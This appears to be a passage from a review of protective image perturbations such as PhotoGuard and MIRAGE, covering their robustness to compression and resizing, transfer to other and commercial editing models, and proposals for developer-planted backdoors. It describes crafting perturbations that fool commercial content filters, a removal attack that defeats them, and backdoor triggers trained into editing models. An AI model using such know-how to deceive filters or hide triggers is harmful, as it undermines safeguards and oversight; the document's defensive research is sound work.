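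Tang and Bharati came closer to testing this by applying sequences of four operations that mixed ordinary processing with AI edits. When a sequence began with ordinary processing, the similarity score hardly changed until the first AI edit, then dropped. Protected photos also ended up less like the originals than unprotected photos put through the same steps, so some protection seems to survive some kinds of processing. However, the curves for sequences that began with processing combine several protection methods and several kinds of change, so they can't be used to determine how well PhotoGuard in particular survives JPEG compression.

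They treat deliberate removal as a separate question. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective perturbations, similarly distinguishes routine processing from removal by someone who knows about the protection, and it classes PhotoGuard's original evaluation as a static laboratory test. The distinction is useful for organizing experiments but less clear in practice, since someone may save a file as a JPEG either routinely or to remove the protection.

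### Shrinking a large photo

Resizing may be harder to avoid than compression. Phone photos often have 10 megapixels or more, while current editing models shrink their input to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels. The PhotoGuard experiments did not include this step because their photos were already 512 by 512 pixels. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* that existing protections lose most of their effect when a model shrinks the photo.

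Shrinking a photo removes part of the perturbation for a reason similar to JPEG compression. PGD tends to spread a perturbation evenly over coarse and fine detail, and a smaller picture can't hold the finest detail. If each side of the photo shrinks by a factor s, about 1/s² of the perturbation's energy remains. For a 12-megapixel photo, about 35% remains if the model works at 4.2 megapixels and 2% if it works at 0.25. In a trial on 2-megapixel photos, Guo and colleagues measured how much a perturbation changed the edit, using LPIPS, a neural-network score of how different two pictures look. The change was 0.157 at full size, 0.077 when each side was half as long, and 0.044 at a third.

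An owner could compute the perturbation on a small copy and enlarge it to fit the photo, but the perturbation would work best near that size, and the owner doesn't know which size a stranger's model will use. Expectation over transformation, the remedy Salman and colleagues had in mind, averages over many sizes instead. Guo and colleagues argue that an average can look good while the protection fails at the largest or smallest sizes. Their method, SRIM, tracks the size at which the protection is currently weakest and works on that size most often, using the same amount of computation.

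The figures from Guo and colleagues support the 2023 proposal more than their argument does. For one test photo, they measured how far the perturbation moved the encoder's code at the least favorable size. The score was 0.44 for a perturbation computed at a single size, 1.37 with averaging and 1.54 with SRIM, so averaging achieved most of the gain. However, all three used the loss that Guo and colleagues had designed. When they added averaging to Mist, an older protection, a model could still turn the shrunken photo into a convincing winter scene.

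## Does it work on models it was not made for, and could developers fix that?

PGD computes a PhotoGuard perturbation from one model's weights, but a malicious editor can choose any model. The protection therefore has to transfer, meaning that the perturbation also spoils edits by models it was not made for. It often transfers between closely related models, but it almost never transferred to the commercial editors that researchers tested in 2026.

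### Why transfer is uncertain

A simplified calculation shows why a perturbation made for one encoder may not work on another. Suppose that each of the 786,432 pixel values in one of the 2023 test photos can shift an encoder's code by one small unit. PGD moves every value in the right direction, so the shifts add up to 786,432 units. Random noise moves about half of the values the wrong way, so most of the shifts cancel, typically leaving about the square root of the total, or 887 units. If a second encoder had entirely unrelated weights, the right directions for it would be unrelated too, and the perturbation would affect it no more than random noise.

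But even if the right direction were the same for both models on only 51% of the values and opposite on the other 49%, the net effect would be 2% of the total, or about 15,700 units, which is almost 18 times the effect of noise. For closely related models, the directions probably match on much more than 51% of the values.

*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested PhotoGuard perturbations made using Stable Diffusion v1.5 on both that model and version 2.0. It used LPIPS to measure how much each edit differed from the edit of the unprotected photo, with higher scores meaning a bigger difference. PhotoGuard's encoder attack scored 0.584 on v1.5 and 0.634 on version 2.0. Scores on different models are not strictly comparable, but these give no sign that the perturbations lost most of their effect on version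 2.0.

Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different kind of denoising network, is harder to protect against. In *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) made encoder-attack perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4. These scored 0.466 on version 1.4, 0.365 on InstructPix2Pix and 0.326 on Stable Diffusion 3.

Newer models may also resist PhotoGuard better even when the defender has their weights. In *SPIN*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made separate perturbations for each model and had two AI models judge success by Dong and colleagues' definition. PhotoGuard's two attacks each succeeded 83% of the time on InstructPix2Pix, but on Stable Diffusion 3 the encoder attack succeeded 58% of the time and the diffusion attack 66%. Full-strength PhotoGuard might do better, because the perturbation budget was 8/255, half the usual one, and PGD ran for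 only 20 steps. But some edits fail even without protection, and those count as successes here.

### Two attempts at better transfer

Zhang and colleagues' method, TDAE, adds to existing protections. It favors perturbations whose effect changes little when the pixels shift slightly, because these tend to depend less on the details of one model. It also searches for changes to the numbers representing the text prompt that would get around the protection, then adjusts the perturbation to block them. For diffusion-attack perturbations made on InstructPix2Pix and tested on Stable Diffusion 3, TDAE raised the LPIPS score from 0.245 to 0.275.

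That is a small gain, and their tables don't include random noise for comparison. Gu and colleagues did test random noise on Stable Diffusion 3, and it scored 0.280. The two results can't be compared directly because the photos and prompts were different, but a score of 0.275 is weak evidence that anything transferred.

Lee and colleagues computed a single pattern that anyone can add to any photo to make the model treat it as if it showed something else, such as a tiger. They trained the pattern on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and tested it on version 2.0. On AI-generated photos it scored 0.660, slightly above PhotoGuard's encoder attack, with a smaller budget of 10/255. On real photos the encoder attack scored higher, at 0.661 against 0.646. The universal pattern's clearer advantage is speed. Adding a ready-made pattern takes almost no computing, while the encoder attack took 8 seconds per image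 on a graphics processor and the diffusion attack took 212.

### A published photo has to beat every later model

Forward compatibility is transfer to models that don't exist yet. The main argument against relying on it predates PhotoGuard and comes from facial recognition research. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied Fawkes and LowKey, two programs that perturb people's photos before they post them. The aim is for a recognition system trained on those photos to learn the wrong features and later fail to recognize the person. Gizmodo consulted one of the researchers, Florian Tramèr, about PhotoGuard in 2022.

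Their argument, like Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' later argument about PhotoGuard, depends on the user having to act first. The user alters a photo once, and the alteration has to fool every model that anyone develops later, because a company that has collected the photo can wait for one that isn't fooled. This differs from an ordinary arms race because improving the protection program doesn't help with photos that the company already has.

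The history of Fawkes supports this. The first version, from July 2020, worked well only against the model it targeted. An update in April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on its new target but failed against MagFace, a face recognition model published the month before. Users of the old version could not regain protection by switching to the update. When half of a person's photos had the old perturbation and half the new, the error rate on the update's own target was only 6%.

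Fawkes interferes with training, while PhotoGuard acts on a finished model, so the results apply to photo editing only by analogy. One experiment by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues is closer to PhotoGuard's situation. They altered pictures to fool four image classifiers that were state of the art in 2015. These pictures also fooled other classifiers of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

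### The 2026 test on commercial editors

By 2026, someone who wanted to edit a photograph maliciously no longer needed to run Stable Diffusion at home, since several companies offered better editing models online. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether PhotoGuard protects against three of them: OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine.

They computed the perturbations on FLUX.2 Klein, a small open model from the FLUX family, with PhotoGuard's usual budget of 16/255. They show example pictures of PhotoGuard spoiling edits on FLUX itself but give no success rate. They then sent 148 protected images to the three services: 100 from a benchmark with varied editing instructions, and 48 photos of people with the instruction to put the person in an office. An AI model judged whether each edit had failed. The final runs took place on June 10,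 2026.

| Share of images protected | Grok Imagine | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 94.0% | 88.5% | 100.0% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 2.0% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 2.0% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| BlurGuard | 2.0% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| TDAE | 7.4% | 12.2% | 14.2% |

A rate of 2.0% means three images out of 148. Even the low figures for PhotoGuard may overstate how well it works, because commercial editors also make mistakes on unprotected photos. For the benchmark images, an edit counted as failed if it didn't follow the instruction faithfully, added anything extra, changed something it should have kept, or looked poor. In the examples that the judge counted as successes for PhotoGuard, the services had returned good-quality pictures that didn't follow the instruction.

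The companies don't publish how their editors work, so some editors may have no encoder resembling the one in FLUX. A photo's owner also can't easily compute a perturbation directly for a company's editor, because PGD needs the model's weights. The owner could estimate gradients by sending the service slightly different pictures and comparing the results, but Nasery and colleagues calculate that this would take thousands of requests and cost more than $50 per image.

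### Making the service refuse

Their own method, also called MIRAGE, leaves the image generator alone and targets the content filter. All the major commercial editors check an uploaded picture before editing it and refuse if it appears to break their rules. MIRAGE makes an ordinary photo look to the filter like sexually explicit material:

δ = arg max Σᵢ φᵢ(x + δ, T), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

T is a small set of explicit images and text descriptions. Each φᵢ is one of eight open models, most of them similar to CLIP, and φᵢ(x + δ, T) measures how similar the perturbed photo is to the set. PGD searches for the perturbation that maximizes the total similarity. At each step it also alters the photo at random, for example by cropping or compressing it, which is the remedy Salman and colleagues had suggested for PhotoGuard.

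Nasery and colleagues never had access to the companies' filters, but their perturbations still worked on them. Filters all have to recognize roughly the same forbidden content, whereas two image generators can differ in almost every respect. Companies also prefer refusing some harmless pictures to producing harmful ones, so a photo doesn't have to look very explicit to be rejected. The filter rejects the photo before any editing happens, so the owner doesn't need to guess the prompt.

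MIRAGE also withstands ordinary processing better than PhotoGuard. All three services still refused all 48 photos of people after JPEG compression at quality 50, and after the photos were halved in size. Cropping and sharpening, as a social network might do for a preview, lowered the refusal rates to between 73% and 77%. The researchers also tried a deliberate attack, using four open models to push the photos away from the explicit material, and the services then refused only 6% to 11% of them. The attack sometimes changed how the person looked, which spoiled few edits on two of the services but more on GPT-Image-2.

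MIRAGE's most serious limit is that it only works on services with a filter. A model that someone runs at home has none, so the perturbation does nothing there. The researchers combined MIRAGE with PhotoGuard in a single perturbation, and in their examples the commercial services refused the photo while FLUX produced damaged edits. This still requires the photo's owner to know which open model the malicious editor will use.

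Companies can also change their filters without notice. Success against Grok fluctuated considerably between early and mid-June 2026. Companies have a reason to fix this weakness, too, because false refusals annoy paying customers. Another risk, which the researchers don't list among their limitations, is that a social network with a similar filter might remove the protected photo or penalize the owner for posting it.

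### What Salman and colleagues asked developers to do

Salman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no perturbation would transfer perfectly to every model and that a purely technical solution would not be enough. They proposed that the companies that build the models take on the work of protecting photographs.

A developer would offer an immunization service for its own models. Because it has the models' weights, it could compute perturbations that work on them, even if it never released the weights. Photo owners would submit their pictures, or a social network would do it for them when they uploaded a photo. The developer would also train each new model to fail on photos that carried the earlier perturbations, so that old photos stayed protected. This is called planting a backdoor, which is normally a form of sabotage. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains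 a particular trigger.

The argument about incentives directly addresses the objection from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. In facial recognition, the company that trains the model wants to defeat the perturbation and has time to find a way. Under the proposal, the developer both creates the perturbation and trains the next model, so it has no reason to break its own protection. Salman and colleagues argue that this removes the obstacle that made the earlier tools fail. They add that policy should encourage or compel developers to take part.

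They did not build such a backdoor, but later work suggests it is feasible. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) describes an editing model that produces a preset picture whenever the input contains an invisible watermark and follows the prompt otherwise. *GuardDoor* (2025) is closer to the proposal. The owner sends a photo to the model's provider and gets back a copy with an invisible trigger. The provider retrains the encoder so that any photo with the trigger produces a meaningless result, such as a black image, while other photos work as before.

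*GuardDoor* reverses PhotoGuard's procedure. PhotoGuard searches for pixel changes that mislead a fixed encoder, whereas *GuardDoor* trains the encoder to be misled by a trigger the provider chooses. This solves a practical problem with the 2023 proposal, because PhotoGuard computes a different perturbation for every photo, leaving developers no single pattern to train into a model. A provider could also choose a trigger that survives compression.

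### Would the proposal work?

Salman and colleagues did not test the proposal, so most of the objections to it are based on analysis rather than experiments. The incentive argument holds only for developers that want the protection to work. Others have reasons not to take part, since they would have to run the service, train every later model on the old triggers, and refuse edits that their competitors accept. One popular editing tool that ignored the scheme would be enough to defeat it, because malicious users could switch to that tool. This makes it important to compel developers to take part, and a law would be easier to enforce against a large company than against volunteers who publish open models.

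A company that runs its own editing service also doesn't need a backdoor. It could put an invisible "do not edit" mark in photos, check uploads for the mark, and refuse to edit any that have it. MIRAGE's success shows that refusing an edit is more effective than trying to spoil it. A backdoor would be more useful in a model that people download, because a user could delete a separate check but not a behavior built into the weights.

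Developers have little control over which model a malicious user chooses. *PersGuard* (2025), which uses backdoors to stop people from training an image generator on someone's photos, assumes that the protectors control how the model is distributed and that malicious users adopt the protected version. For photo editing, a malicious user could keep using an older model or try to remove the backdoor from a new one through further training.

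Nobody can add a backdoor to copies of open models that people have already downloaded. A photo's owner can still compute an ordinary PhotoGuard perturbation for these copies. Salman and colleagues call this backward compatibility. Because a downloaded copy doesn't change, the perturbation doesn't become outdated on it, although compression and purification can still remove the perturbation.

Photos already online are harder to protect, because a social network could immunize the pictures it stores but not the copies that other people have saved. A malicious editor needs only one unprotected photo. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unprotected photo could also greatly weaken the protection of a person's other photos against facial recognition.

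Finally, each photo would need protection from many developers' models. If three services each added their own perturbation of up to 16/255 in turn, a pixel value could move by as much as 48/255, and the later perturbations might disturb the earlier ones. A joint perturbation could stay within the limit for one, but that limit would have to cover protection against every model. The combination of MIRAGE and PhotoGuard shows that two aims can fit within one limit, at least in a few examples. Covering every major editor would be much harder, and companies would be reluctant to share the weights needed to compute the joint perturbation.

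Developers could instead agree on one common trigger. This is probably the most practical version of the idea, but anyone who learned to remove the trigger from one photo could remove it from all of them. People could also add the trigger to pictures that others have good reason to edit.

In the tests from June 2026, none of the three commercial editors reliably failed on ordinary PhotoGuard perturbations. This rules out that their developers had adapted them to do so, but not that a developer offers immunization with its own pattern.

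### Refusals, watermarks and signed photos

A company can also limit the harm by filtering requests to its editing service and refusing those that look harmful. This protects people who have never heard of immunization, including those whose photos were online long before the service existed, and the company can improve its filter at any time. But the filter works only on that company's service and, unlike immunization, depends on recognizing misuse. A request to put someone in an office looks harmless, even if the person in the photo would object.

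Watermarks and provenance records help people find out where a picture came from. Google's SynthID watermarks AI-generated content. The C2PA standard, which Google, OpenAI and TikTok use, records how a picture was made and whether AI was involved. Unlike immunization, these tools can help viewers recognize a fake even if the original photo was unprotected. But a label does little for the victim of a sexualized image, which can humiliate them even if every viewer knows it is fake.

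In September 2026, with the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple introduced a way to prove that a photo is genuine. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains how it works. If the user turns on a special mode, the camera sensor signs the raw image data with a secret cryptographic key before the data leave the sensor. The phone stores the result as a kind of digital negative. The user can later send it to Apple's servers, which check the signature, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign that too. The user ends up with a normal photo, which they can edit freely, and a Reference Image of what the sensor captured.

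If someone maliciously edits a photo, its owner could use the Reference Image to show what the original looked like, which an immunized photo can't do. But the signature doesn't prevent the edit, and it doesn't help with photos taken on other cameras or before the feature existed. An owner could use both methods by keeping the signed Reference Image and posting an immunized copy.
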